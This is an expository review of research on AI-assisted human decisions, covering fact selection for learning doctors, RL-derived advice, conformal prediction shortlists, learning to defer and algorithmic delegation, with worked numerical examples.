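A fact is useful only if the person knows what it means. Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, study a program that chooses facts for someone who may misinterpret them at first but learns by using them. A doctor predicts an outcome Y, such as the severity of an infection, from test results:

Y = c + a_1·X_1 + a_2·X_2 + … + a_n·X_n

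The test results are independent, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Test i has a true weight of a_i, and the doctor believes its weight is h_i. The program chooses up to k tests, and the doctor treats the missing results as average.

Leaving out test i adds a_i² to the expected squared error. Including it adds (a_i − h_i)², because the doctor gives it the wrong weight. The value of including it is therefore

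a_i² − (a_i − h_i)².

The first part measures how informative the test is and the second how badly the doctor misreads it. In one of their examples, the doctor greatly overrates the best test:

| Test | True weight | Doctor's weight | Value now | Value once learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.16 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.0075 | 0.01 |

For a single patient, the program should choose tests 2 and 3, which gives an error of 0.0925. Using all three gives 0.2525, which is worse than the 0.14 the doctor would get with no tests.

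But if the program never chooses test 1, the doctor never learns to read it. Suppose the doctor learns the true weight of a test after using it once. With all three tests, the error is 0.2525 for the first patient and zero after that. With only tests 2 and 3, it is 0.0925 for the first patient and 0.09 for each later one. The total error over three patients is 0.2525 with all three tests and 0.2725 with two, so teaching the doctor to read test 1 lowers the total error if there are at least three patients.

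To compare schedules over a longer period, let δ be the weight given to each patient relative to the one before. It can also stand for the chance that the doctor will treat another patient with the program's help. Let φ(t) be the share of the doctor's original squared error about a test that remains after t uses. Always including test i is then worth

a_i² / (1 − δ) − (a_i − h_i)² · [φ(0) + δφ(1) + δ²φ(2) + …].

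With these values, test 1 is worth including if the doctor can expect to treat more than about 2.8 patients. If the doctor learns slowly, correcting only a tenth of the remaining error in the weight with each use, the threshold is about 10 patients.

Noti and colleagues prove that the program can do as well as possible by choosing the same set of tests for every patient, so it doesn't need to start with familiar tests and introduce harder ones later. In their model, a test is equally hard to learn whenever the doctor starts, so waiting only delays the benefit. If starting with set B and switching to set A later is better than using A throughout, then using B throughout is at least as good as switching.

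This makes the best schedule easy to find. The program calculates the long-run value of each test, sorts the tests by value and takes the top k, leaving out any with a negative value. As δ rises or the doctor learns faster, the program chooses more informative tests. If δ is close enough to 1, it chooses the k most informative tests, however badly the doctor misreads them at first.

Small errors in the program's knowledge of the doctor don't matter much, because they change the choice of test only when the tests are close in value, and then the wrong test is almost as good as the right one.

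The result leaves no role for a gradual curriculum because, in the model, understanding one test never makes another easier to understand, the doctor never forgets, and early mistakes don't make the doctor stop using the program. Changing any of these assumptions could make the order of teaching matter.

The model also adds up errors across patients, although the first patient is harmed by the errors the doctor makes while learning. A hospital could reduce that harm by letting doctors practise on past cases with known outcomes.

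### Tips from past decisions

Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2025), in *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether one short piece of advice could teach people a better strategy. Participants managed a virtual kitchen that had to serve four burgers as quickly as possible. Each burger needed chopping, cooking and plating, in that order, and the workers took different numbers of steps:

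| Worker | Chopping | Cooking | Plating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chef | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Sous-chef | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Server | 3 | 12 | 1 |

In the normal game, participants played three rounds with all three workers. In the disrupted game, they played two rounds with all three and then four without the chef. The fastest possible times were 20 steps with the chef and 34 without. Participants had to discover the workers' speeds by assigning tasks.

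To find a tip, the researchers trained a program to play well by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards. They used it to estimate Q(s, a), the total reward from taking action a in situation s and playing as well as possible afterwards. They then considered simple rules of the form "in this situation, take this action". For each rule, they went through the records of 355 earlier players, replaced the players' actions wherever the rule applied, and added up the resulting values of Q. The rule with the highest total became the tip.

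This method favours tips about the mistakes that hurt players' performance most. It assumes that players follow the tip and that following it doesn't greatly change which situations they reach later.

In the main experiment, the researchers randomly assigned people to get no tip, the algorithm's tip, the tip that earlier players most often recommended, or a tip from a simpler algorithm that copied frequent actions in the best strategy. The analysis covers 1,317 people in the normal game and 1,011 in the disrupted one. Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, in *Online Appendix for Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, give these average times for the final round:

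| Source of tip | Normal game: tip | Steps | Disrupted game: tip | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.86 | – | 37.82 |
| Algorithm | Chef should never plate | 22.99 | Server should cook twice | 37.14 |
| Earlier players | Strategically leave some workers idle | 24.06 | Server should cook once | 37.62 |
| Simpler algorithm | Chef should chop once | 24.04 | Sous-chef should plate twice | 38.37 |

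For the algorithm's tip in the normal game, the main paper gives 22.5 steps, while the appendix gives 22.99. By the appendix's figures, the tip closed about a fifth of the gap between unaided players' time and the best possible time in each game. It also helped more people find the best strategy. In the final round of the disrupted game, 19% of those who saw the tip played perfectly, compared with less than 1% in every other group.

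The analysis leaves out more than a third of the people who attempted the normal game and almost half of those who attempted the disrupted one, because they didn't finish or didn't meet the conditions for inclusion. One condition was completing rounds within 45 steps, which a good tip could make easier, so the groups in the analysis may not be perfectly comparable.

The tip "sous-chef should plate twice" was correct, but people who saw it did worse than people who saw no tip. It concerns the end of the game, after the important decisions about cooking. The tip "server should cook twice" deals with the main bottleneck. People who saw it also became more likely to have the sous-chef plate two burgers and the server chop once, which are both parts of the best strategy that the tip doesn't mention.

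Many people ignored the algorithm's tip at first, because they had just learned to keep the server, the slowest cook, away from cooking. The share who followed it more than doubled over the four rounds. The earlier players' tip was wrong, but more people followed it, probably because it was closer to what they already believed. If people ignore unfamiliar advice, they can't learn from using it. Noti and colleagues leave out this difficulty, since the doctor in their model always uses the tests the program selects.

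### Whether people kept the lesson

In a follow-up with 1,496 people, Bastani and colleagues tried to get more people to follow the tip in the disrupted game. For the first two rounds without the chef, they paid some people to follow it, told others that high-performing players had followed it, and did both for a third group. A fourth group got a curriculum that introduced the advice gradually.

Payment and social pressure made people more likely to follow the tip, and the effect lasted after the researchers withdrew them. In the final round, compliance was 18% higher among people who had earlier received payment than among those who had seen only the tip. But the paid group's average time improved by only 0.4 steps, and the other incentives made no clear difference to performance. The curriculum did not meaningfully raise compliance by the end of the game. To perform better, people apparently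 had to work out how to fit the advice into the rest of their strategy, as well as follow it.

These results show that a habit can outlast an incentive within one session of about half an hour. They don't show whether people remembered the lesson without help, because the tip stayed on the screen in every round where it applied. Testing that would have required removing the tip and asking people to play again, preferably days later.

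## Narrowing the options to a shortlist

A program can also help by removing options. A doctor with ten possible diagnoses to consider might see only the three that the program rates most likely, and then choose one of them. Highlighting limits the facts a person sees but leaves every decision open, whereas a shortlist limits the decisions themselves. The message R is now a set of options, the decision D has to come from that set, and Y is the correct option. The chance of a correct decision is

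P(D = Y) = P(Y is in R) × P(D = Y | Y is in R).

The first factor is the list's coverage and the second is the chance of picking correctly from a list that contains the answer. A longer list raises coverage but usually makes picking harder. Suppose the program orders the ten diagnoses by likelihood and shows only the first few:

| Diagnoses shown | Coverage | Chance of picking correctly | Correct decisions |
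|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 100% | 70% |
| 2 | 85% | 93% | 79% |
| 3 | 92% | 90% | 83% |
| 4 | 95% | 86% | 82% |
| 10 | 100% | 75% | 75% |

The program makes the decision when its list has one diagnosis, and gives the doctor no help when the list has ten. A list of three works better than either, so the doctor and program together outperform each alone (complementarity), and the doctor never has to judge when to trust the program. If the designer knows the figures in the table and picks the best length, the average result will be at least as good as the doctor's or the program's alone.

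### Why two equally good rankings can improve on each other

*When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023) studies a program that ranks a set of items imperfectly and shows its top few to a person, who also ranks them imperfectly and picks their favourite. It finds that a shortlist with more than one item, but not all of them, can lead to better choices than the person or the program would make alone, even when the two are equally accurate.

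A small example shows why. Treatment A is better than B, and B is better than C. The program and the doctor each produce rankings with these frequencies, and their errors are independent:

| Ranking | Times out of 21 |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 8 |
| A, C, B | 4 |
| B, A, C | 4 |
| B, C, A | 2 |
| C, A, B | 2 |
| C, B, A | 1 |

The doctor and the program, each working alone, put treatment A first 12 times out of 21 (57%). If the program shows the doctor its top two treatments, A is on the list 86% of the time. The doctor picks A in 70% of those cases, so A is chosen 60% of the time overall. The improvement comes from cases where the program removes a treatment the doctor would have wrongly preferred.

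Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias also found that the benefit disappears when the list's order influences the person. Suppose the doctor in the example goes only by position, choosing the first treatment two times out of three and the second otherwise. The program puts A first 12 times out of 21 and second 6 times, so the doctor picks A 10 times out of 21, or 48%, which is lower than the 57% that the doctor or the program achieves alone. Showing the list in random order might prevent this.

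### How conformal prediction builds a list

Some cases are obvious and others aren't, so a list of fixed length is often too long or too short. Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, vary the length with a statistical method that gives the list a chosen coverage. Statisticians call the resulting list a prediction set. The method needs a classifier, which gives each possible answer a score between 0 and 1, and m past cases with known answers:

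1. Choose an acceptable share of misses, α.
2. For each past case, calculate 1 minus the classifier's score for the correct answer. A high result means that the classifier was badly wrong.
3. Sort these results from lowest to highest and take the one in position (m + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This is the cutoff.
4. For a new case, list every answer for which 1 minus the score is no higher than the cutoff.

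With 99 past cases and α = 10%, the cutoff is the 90th result. If that result is 0.8, the list contains every diagnosis with a score of at least 0.2. A patient with scores of 0.70, 0.22, 0.05 and 0.03 gets a list of two diagnoses, and a patient with one diagnosis at 0.95 gets a list of one.

If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 earlier ones, the new result is equally likely to fall in any of 100 positions among them. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the correct diagnosis is on the list. In general,

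1 − α ≤ P(Y is in R) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(m + 1).

This holds no matter how poor the classifier is, although a poor one produces longer lists. But the guarantee holds only on average. With a particular set of 99 past cases, true coverage typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points. Coverage can also be much lower for a rare disease than for a common one.

### Finding the length that suits people

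People who use conformal prediction usually fix the coverage in advance, often at 90% or 95%. Coverage is only one of the two factors in a correct decision, so a standard target need not be best for the person choosing. In the first table, the list with 95% coverage does slightly worse than the list with 92%.

With m past cases there are only m possible cutoffs, so Straitouri and colleagues compare them all. They estimate the chance of picking correctly from the mistakes people make without help. Let C(y′ | y) be the share of people who choose y′ unaided when the correct answer is y. For a list that contains y, they assume

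P(D = y | R, Y = y) = C(y | y) / (sum of C(y′ | y) over every y′ in R).

For example, suppose that when patients have disease A, 60% of doctors diagnose A, 30% B and 10% C. The formula predicts that 67% (60/90) will choose A from a list of A and B, and 86% (60/70) from a list of A and C. Removing B helps more because doctors confuse A with B more often than with C.

The formula assumes that removing an option never changes people's relative preferences among the rest, but psychologists have found many exceptions. In simulations based on the formula, with photographs of ten kinds of object, people's accuracy rose from about 94.7% alone to between 98.7% and 99.0% with the lists. The three classifiers scored between 92.8% and 96.4% alone, and the best lists of fixed length reached at most 98.0%. In simulations with artificial data, more skilled people did best with longer lists, which are less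 likely to leave out an answer they would have found. No real person used the lists in any of these tests.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, learned the best cutoff from people's actual choices instead of using a formula. Their method assumes counterfactual monotonicity, which means that someone who picks the correct answer from a list would also have picked it after other options were removed. It follows that someone who fails with a list containing the answer would also have failed if more options had been added.

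This lets a single choice provide evidence about many cutoffs, because each list contains all the shorter ones. Suppose a doctor picks the correct diagnosis from a list of five, and the program had ranked it third. The doctor would then also have succeeded with the top three or four, and would certainly have failed with the top one or two. Only lists longer than five remain unknown. The method tests a cutoff in the middle, infers the results for at least half of the others, and repeats this with the rest. It also drops any cutoff that is clearly worse than another. Over T cases, regret (the correct decisions lost while learning) grows at most in proportion to

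√(T · log m · log T),

whereas a standard method that learns about each cutoff separately has a guarantee with m in place of log m.

Nobody can test the assumption directly, because a person can judge a case for the first time only once. A weaker version, interventional monotonicity, requires only that people on average succeed at least as often with a shorter list that contains the answer as with a longer one. Researchers can test that by assigning lists of different lengths.

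### What happened when people used the lists

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez ran such a test with 2,751 people recruited on Prolific, who made 194,407 choices. The participants classified 1,200 distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. People alone were right 76.0% of the time and the classifier alone 84.8%. The researchers collected answers for every list that any cutoff could produce, so they could compare the cutoffs afterwards.

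Except on very easy photographs, people were more accurate with shorter lists, provided the list contained the right answer, as the weaker assumption predicts. When the researchers scrambled the results for all the photographs to break this pattern, one version of their method found a cutoff that was only 3.8% less successful than the best cutoff.

The experiment also compared strict lists, which people had to choose from, with optional lists, which included the choice "Other". Strict lists did better at every cutoff that performed well, even though optional lists let people give the correct answer when the program had left it out. People using optional lists did this less often than they failed to choose a correct answer that was on the list. This doesn't fully explain the difference, because some of them would also have chosen wrongly from a strict list.

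The participants were members of the public looking at photographs of everyday objects, and had no private information about the photographs. A doctor who has examined the patient may have better reasons for going outside the list, so optional lists could do better in a hospital. There is some evidence that lists help professionals. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) cites a study by Jain and colleagues of a Google tool that lists possible skin conditions. The tool improved doctors' and nurses' diagnoses in one of every eight to ten cases.

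### When the list leaves out the right answer

A strict list makes an error certain whenever it omits the correct answer. If the person would have been right without the list, Straitouri and colleagues call the error counterfactual harm. Suppose doctors use the list of three diagnoses from the first table for 1,000 patients. They would diagnose 750 patients correctly on their own and 828 with the list. The list omits the correct diagnosis for 80 patients. If the doctors would have diagnosed 40 of those correctly on their own, the list harms those 40 and helps 118 others.

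Under counterfactual monotonicity, these 40 are the only patients harmed. A hospital can therefore estimate the harm before it introduces the lists, using records of the program's scores and doctors' unaided diagnoses. Under the weaker assumption, some doctors might do worse with a list that contains the answer, as long as at least as many do better. Up to 210 more patients could then be harmed, so the hospital can only estimate a range of 40 to 250. It can set a limit on harm and rule out cutoffs that exceed it, but the researchers found a trade-off between reducing harm and raising accuracy. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) presents a method meant to avoid such harm, in which the person and the AI build the list together.

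A shortlist chosen only for accuracy can be strange. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three possible answers, presented here as diseases A, B and C, with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. When a patient has A, doctors are equally likely to choose any of the three. When a patient has B or C, doctors choose correctly 60% of the time and otherwise choose A.

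| List | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| A | 40% |
| A and B | 41% |
| A, B and C | 49% |
| B and C | 60% |

The best list leaves out A, the most likely disease, because doctors never confuse B with C. Conformal prediction can't produce this list, since it adds answers in order of likelihood. But the list guarantees a wrong diagnosis for every patient with A, including the one-third whom doctors would otherwise have diagnosed correctly. No hospital should use this list if A is dangerous.

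De Toni and colleagues prove that finding the most accurate list is NP-hard in general, and so is guaranteeing a reasonably good approximation. They propose a greedy method that repeatedly adds the answer that most improves predicted accuracy and keeps the best list it finds. In simulations with the most distorted photographs, people scored 60.3% alone, 86.0% with the best conformal lists and 87.4% with the greedy ones. With the least distorted photographs, the two methods tied. The simulated people chose exactly as the greedy method assumed, so its small advantage might not hold for real people.

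### Narrowing actions in a sequence of decisions

Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, applied the same idea to a game in which each decision affects the next. Players tried to contain a wildfire on a grid of 100 forest tiles. At each step they put out one burning tile, and then the fire could spread to neighbouring tiles. The 1,600 players, recruited on Prolific, each played 10 games.

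The researchers trained a neural network to play. It gave every action a value, which they rescaled so that the best action had a value of 1 and the worst 0. Players could choose only actions whose value, plus a small random boost, came within ε of the best. With ε = 0 they could usually choose only the highest-valued action, and with ε = 1 they could choose any burning tile. Lists were therefore short when one action stood out and longer when several were almost equally good.

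The random boost makes the average result change smoothly with ε, so games played at one value also provide evidence about nearby values. The search method uses this. It divides the range of ε into intervals, tests the middle of each, drops intervals whose results are too far below the best, and splits each remaining interval in half. Then it tests again, with more games per interval. In replays of the collected data, it found a good setting with fewer games than a search that tested the whole range evenly.

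Players with help did best when ε was around 0.1. Their reward, which is roughly minus the number of tiles lost, was 29.65% better than that of people playing without help and 2.31% better than the network's, so they lost about 30% and 2% fewer tiles respectively.

This is complementarity, but the lead over the network is small. The researchers tried more than 40 values of ε and reported the best, which tends to exaggerate the advantage. The difference was statistically significant when they pooled the results for values from 0.08 to 0.12. The network had a description of the whole board, so the players probably contributed by spotting its mistakes among actions it valued almost equally. People with private information might contribute more. Varying ε with the situation, instead of fixing it for the whole game, might also improve results.

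### When only the person knows what is best

When a choice depends on taste, such as which headphones to buy, the program has to learn what this person wants, because it can't learn the correct answer from other people's cases. People find it tiring both to describe their taste and to look through a long list. Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria (2026), in *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search*, ask how much describing and how much looking people should do when they state their wishes directly instead of leaving the program to infer them from their actions.

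In their model, the person's taste U and each product are directions in a space with d dimensions, which represent features such as price and style. A product's match with the person's taste is 1 if it is perfect, 0 if it is unrelated and −1 if it is the opposite. The person sends an imprecise description, sees n products and takes the best. The payoff is

best match on the list − λ_s · log n − λ_c · I,

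where I is the amount of information in the description, measured by how much it changes the program's beliefs about U. The costs λ_s and λ_c reflect how tiring the person finds searching and describing.

The best combination of describing and searching depends on how the program picks products. A generative model might draw them at random from its probability distribution over what the person wants. Suppose the description has a match of 0.8 with the person's real taste. A product that fits the description exactly also has a match of 0.8, but a random draw has an average match of only 0.64, because it differs from the description by about as much as the person's taste does. Seeing several draws makes up for part of this loss. When describing takes sufficiently little effort relative to searching, it is therefore best to do some of both, which Dong and colleagues call the hybrid regime. If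 describing takes more than a certain amount of effort, as it might for someone who is window-shopping, it is best to browse without giving a description.

A better program gives the description extra weight, and more of it when the list is short. For a large number of dimensions, the formulas of Dong and colleagues then simplify to

best match = √(1 − e^(−2(I + log n)/d)).

Only the sum of I and log n matters, so the person should use only whichever takes less effort. Answering one yes-or-no question that splits the possibilities in half adds as much as doubling the list. The hybrid regime disappears, which suggests that mixing mainly compensated for random recommendations.

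In practice, some features are easier to describe than others. When the researchers split the features into an easier group and a harder one, the best approach was to state the easy ones and browse for the hard ones. A shopper might give a price limit and a size, and the program could then show products that meet both requirements but vary widely in style.

The length of the best list, n, can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, d, as n = e^(αd), where α depends on the costs. Dong and colleagues give a case with 15 effective dimensions (the features that really matter to the choice) and plausible costs, in which the best list has 15 products. They state that α is 0.15, but the formula then gives about 9 products, and a list of 15 would need an α of about 0.18. Either list is short enough to read, but with 30 dimensions and an α of 0.18, the list would have more than 200 products.

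The model assumes that people always find the best product on the list, so a longer list takes more effort but, unlike in the diagnosis example, never causes mistakes. It also assumes that lengthening the list from 100 products to 200 adds no more effort than lengthening it from 10 to 20. For someone who reads every description, it would add ten times as much work, so they should get a shorter list than the model recommends.

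Showing only one product creates a different problem for people with unusual tastes. According to Dong and colleagues, *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2024) showed that a single output can be substantially biased when people's preferences differ. Suppose users of a writing assistant want an average formality of 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, and one asks for a 9. If requests are imprecise, the program's best single output might be a 7, halfway between the request and the average. A user who asks for a 5 would still get a 5, but one who wants a 9 has to write a more detailed request or accept a text closer to what others get.

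Dong and colleagues argue that offering several recommendations can reduce this bias. If the assistant offered versions at 5, 7 and 9, the unusual user could choose the last. Dong and colleagues can't use their own model to measure how large this benefit is, because it assumes that tastes are spread evenly in all directions, so there is no typical product for the recommendations to be biased towards.

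## Building an algorithm to which people hand over decisions

With a shortlist, a person still takes part in every decision. Letting an algorithm make some decisions alone saves more time, but someone has to choose which ones. In deferral, the algorithm chooses which cases to pass to a person, as in the fact-checking policy that left people only the statements the AI was unsure about. In delegation, the person chooses which cases to hand to the algorithm, as when someone lets a program book a flight. The algorithm can base its choice only on X, and the person only on what they can see, so deferral and delegation call for different designs.

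### Training an algorithm to defer

Under an older method, rejection learning, a program declines to answer when its confidence is too low, whoever takes the case next. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed learning to defer, which also considers how good that person is. In an example adapted from theirs, a program sorts 100 patients with skin problems into three kinds:

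| Suspected problem | Patients | Program right | Doctor right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigmented melanoma | 50 | 92% | 88% |
| Unpigmented melanoma | 20 | 65% | 55% |
| Infection | 30 | 80% | 95% |

The program alone gets 83 patients right and the doctor alone 83.5. If the program hands the doctor every case where its confidence is below 75%, those cases include the unpigmented melanomas, and the total falls to 81. Handing over only the infections raises the total to 87.5. Madras and colleagues show that the older method is equivalent to learning to defer only if the person does equally well on every case. They add that a program should defer less often on patients from a group the doctor is biased against.

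Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the objective as the total chance of an error. Let h(X) be the program's answer, and let s(X) be 1 if it passes the case on and 0 if it doesn't. The designer chooses both to minimise

P(s(X) = 0 and h(X) ≠ Y) + P(s(X) = 1 and D_alone ≠ Y),

where Y is the correct answer and D_alone is again the person's unaided decision. The best rule is to pass on a case when

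P(D_alone = Y | X) ≥ max over y of P(Y = y | X),

which means when the person is at least as likely to be right as the program. The program doesn't need the person's private information to apply this rule. It only has to learn from past decisions which kinds of case the person handles well.

Mozannar and Sontag train such a program by treating "pass it on" as one more possible answer. The model's score improves when it puts more weight on the correct answer and, if the person got the case right, when it puts more weight on passing it on. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the weight on each answer becomes that answer's probability divided by 1 + P(D_alone = Y | X), where P(D_alone = Y | X) is the probability that the person, deciding alone, is right. The weight on passing the case on becomes P(D_alone = Y | X) divided by the same number. Suppose a suspected infection has two possible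 diagnoses, with probabilities of 80% and 20%, and the doctor is right in 95% of such cases. The weights are then 0.41 and 0.10 for the diagnoses and 0.49 for passing it on, so the doctor gets the case.

Training the model together with the rule for handing over cases matters when the model is too simple to do well on all patients. A perfectly flexible model would give the same answers whether or not a doctor was available. In one of Mozannar and Sontag's examples, the model can separate diagnoses only with a straight line, and the doctor is always right about the larger of two groups of patients. A model trained to diagnose all patients alone ends up with a line that fits neither group. With joint training, the model fits the smaller group and leaves the larger one to the doctor.

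### When the person's behaviour changes

The objective assumes that people decide a deferred case as they would have without the program, but knowing that the program deferred can change their decision. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) found, in experiments with conservation data, that the message accompanying a deferral significantly affected people's accuracy. Telling them that the program had deferred, without revealing its prediction, improved their judgements. But *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and Banovic, 2025) found that clinicians who learned that an AI had abstained were more likely to leave patients who needed treatment untreated. They may have taken the abstention as reassurance. A hospital therefore can't predict the results of deferral just from records of unaided decisions.

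People's accuracy also changes during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity, the share of healthy patients correctly cleared, fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues let the person's chance of being right vary over time and train a program to estimate it from the usual pattern and the person's recent results.

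They tested this on image classification with simulated people, whose accuracy followed that of three real annotators over a session. Overall accuracy was 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points higher than with ordinary learning to defer. Withholding recent results lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points, so most of the gain came from learning the usual pattern. Recent results mattered more when someone departed from that pattern. But the program receives a person's results only on the cases it passes on, so if it stops deferring to a tired doctor, it gets no data showing when the doctor has recovered. It would help to keep passing the doctor an occasional case.

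### When reviewers are scarce

The rule above also assumes that a person is always free to take the next case. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, note that Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and had about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer each month. Platforms often send a post for review when its estimated harm is close to the threshold for removal, which can waste reviewers' time.

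Suppose half of the posts of one kind do 1 unit of harm per day and the other half do 1 unit of good. Their average effect is zero, exactly on the borderline between keeping and removing them. Whether the platform keeps or removes them all, it loses an average of 0.5 units per post per day compared with perfect decisions. Among posts of a second kind, 20% do 10 units of harm per day and the rest do 5 units of good. The platform keeps them all because they do good on average, but this loses an average of 2 units per post per day. Reviewing a post of the second kind is therefore worth four times as much, although the average for that kind is further from the borderline.

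Lykouris and Weng's rule multiplies this avoidable loss by the number of days a post stays up, and sends the post for review if the result, times a chosen weight, exceeds the number of similar posts already waiting. With a weight of 1 and posts that stay up for ten days, the platform would send a post of the first kind only if fewer than 5 were waiting, and one of the second kind only if fewer than 20 were. *Queue & AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about people who check AI drafts. The busier they are, the higher the risk of error has to be before a check is worthwhile.

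The reviewers' decisions also serve as training data. If the program never sends a certain kind of post for review, it gets no data that could correct its mistakes on that kind. Lykouris and Weng therefore move one post at a time to the front of the review queue when the program may be misclassifying that kind of post for lack of data.

Their model assumes that reviewers are always right. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) simulated reviewers who sometimes make mistakes. A deferral rule designed for perfect reviewers raised accuracy from 92.7% without review to 93.6% when reviewers were right 95% of the time, but lowered it to 91.3% when they were right 90% of the time.

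### Asking for part of a judgement

Giving each case to either the person or the program wastes information when the answer depends on facts split between them. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four possible answers that depend on two yes-or-no facts. The program has one fact and the expert has the other, so each can narrow the answer down to two and is right half the time. Accuracy stays at 50% no matter how the program divides the cases. If the expert supplies the missing fact and a second model uses both, accuracy is 100%. When the program can ask only a limited number of times, it should ask in the cases where the expert's information would most reduce the expected loss.

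Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, apply this idea within a single case. An AI scores every aspect of a document, and a person judges only a few of them. In their linear model, the value of asking about one aspect is

(effect on the outcome)² × (variance in the human judgement that the AI's scores don't explain).

Asking people about an aspect is useful when they have information the AI lacks, which a large gap between their scores and the AI's doesn't establish. If the AI scores every paper exactly 2 points too high for clarity, the designer can subtract 2. But if it gives every paper the same score for evidence while human scores vary widely, only a person can supply the missing information.

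Tan and colleagues tested the rule on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, by predicting each paper's average reviewer score on a scale from 1 to 10. Predictions based on scores from GPT-5-mini, an inexpensive model, had an average error of about 0.70. Adding human judgements on three of ten aspects reduced the error to 0.475, slightly better than the 0.481 from human judgements on all ten without the AI. The rule chose the same three aspects for every paper (evidence, originality and significance), so a fixed checklist would have worked equally well. Asking people about the aspects on which they and the AI were likely to disagree most gave clearly worse predictions.

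In this test, a language model extracted the judgements from existing reviews instead of reviewers answering questions, and the same reviewers' scores were the target, which probably makes the results look better than they would be in practice. The rule never selected ethics, because fewer than 4% of reviews discussed it. Tan and colleagues recommend that a person always assess such aspects, whatever the formula's result.

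### When the person chooses what to hand over

In delegation, the person decides whether to use the algorithm before seeing what it would do. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) studies how to build a delegate, an algorithm that makes a whole decision without the person reviewing it. If several cases look the same to the person, they have to keep all of them or hand over all of them. Similarly, the delegate has to take the same action in all cases with the same X.

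Suppose an agent buys plane tickets. The user knows whether a trip is for a holiday or a wedding, and the agent knows whether the market is quiet or busy. All four combinations are equally likely. The correct action Y is the amount to pay above the usual fare, in tens of dollars:

| Trip | Quiet market | Busy market |
|---|---|---|
| Holiday | 0 | 1 |
| Wedding | 0 | 10 |

The model is meant for preferences too subtle to explain fully, unlike the purpose of the trip, which a real user could tell the agent.

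The loss is the squared difference between the amount paid and Y. The user can't tell a quiet market from a busy one, so their best choice alone is to pay the average for each kind of trip, 0.5 for holidays and 5 for weddings. Their average losses are then 0.25 for holidays and 25 for weddings. The agent can't tell holidays from weddings, so the best standalone agent pays the average for each kind of market, 0 when it is quiet and 5.5 when it is busy. Its average loss is about 10.1 for each kind of trip.

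Greenwood and colleagues assume that the user knows, perhaps from experience, who does better on average in each group. The user therefore keeps holidays and hands over weddings. But if the agent handles only weddings, it has no reason to allow for holidays, and it should pay 10 in a busy market:

| Agent | Loss on holidays | Loss on weddings | Average if it handles every trip | Average if the user keeps holidays |
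|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best standalone agent | 10.1 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 5.2 |
| Best delegate | 40.5 | 0 | 20.3 | 0.125 |

The best delegate is much worse than the standalone agent at holidays, but this does no harm because the user never hands over decisions about holidays. The best delegate's advantage has no upper limit. Suppose the correct amount for a wedding in a busy market is N instead of 10. When N is large, the average loss is 1/8 + (N − 1)²/16 with the standalone agent and 1/8 with the best delegate. For N = 100, these losses are about 613 and 0.125.

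More generally, if the correct amounts for weddings are a and b, the lowest possible average loss is

min{1, (a − b)², a² + (b − 1)²} / 8.

The three terms correspond to building the agent for weddings only, for holidays only and for both. Building it for both is best when weddings and holidays call for almost the same amounts, because the agent then loses little by not telling them apart.

A company that wants people to use its agent as often as possible may build a worse one. Suppose the correct amounts for weddings are −9 in a quiet market and 10 in a busy one. An agent that pays 0 in a quiet market and 1 in a busy one has no loss on holidays. Its loss on weddings is 81, but the user's would be about 90 without it, so the user hands over both kinds of decision. The average loss is 40.5, compared with 0.125 for an agent that serves only weddings.

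### Why the best delegate is hard to find

The designer's problem reduces to choosing which of the user's groups the delegate should serve, because the best delegate for any set of groups takes the average correct action over that set in each situation it can recognise. Greenwood and colleagues prove that if the designer picks the best set, the user will hand over the decisions in exactly those groups.

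With 20 groups, the designer has more than a million sets to compare. The designer can't assess each group separately, because adding one changes the delegate's actions in all the others. Greenwood and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard by showing that it is at least as hard as finding the largest set of people in a network who all know one another.

The problem becomes manageable if either side has only a few features that the other lacks. It is also manageable if the correct action is a sum, Y = u + w, where u depends on the user's information, w depends on the agent's, and u and w are independent. A user who keeps a group knows u, so their loss is the variance of w. The agent can compute w, so its loss is the variance of u across the groups it serves.

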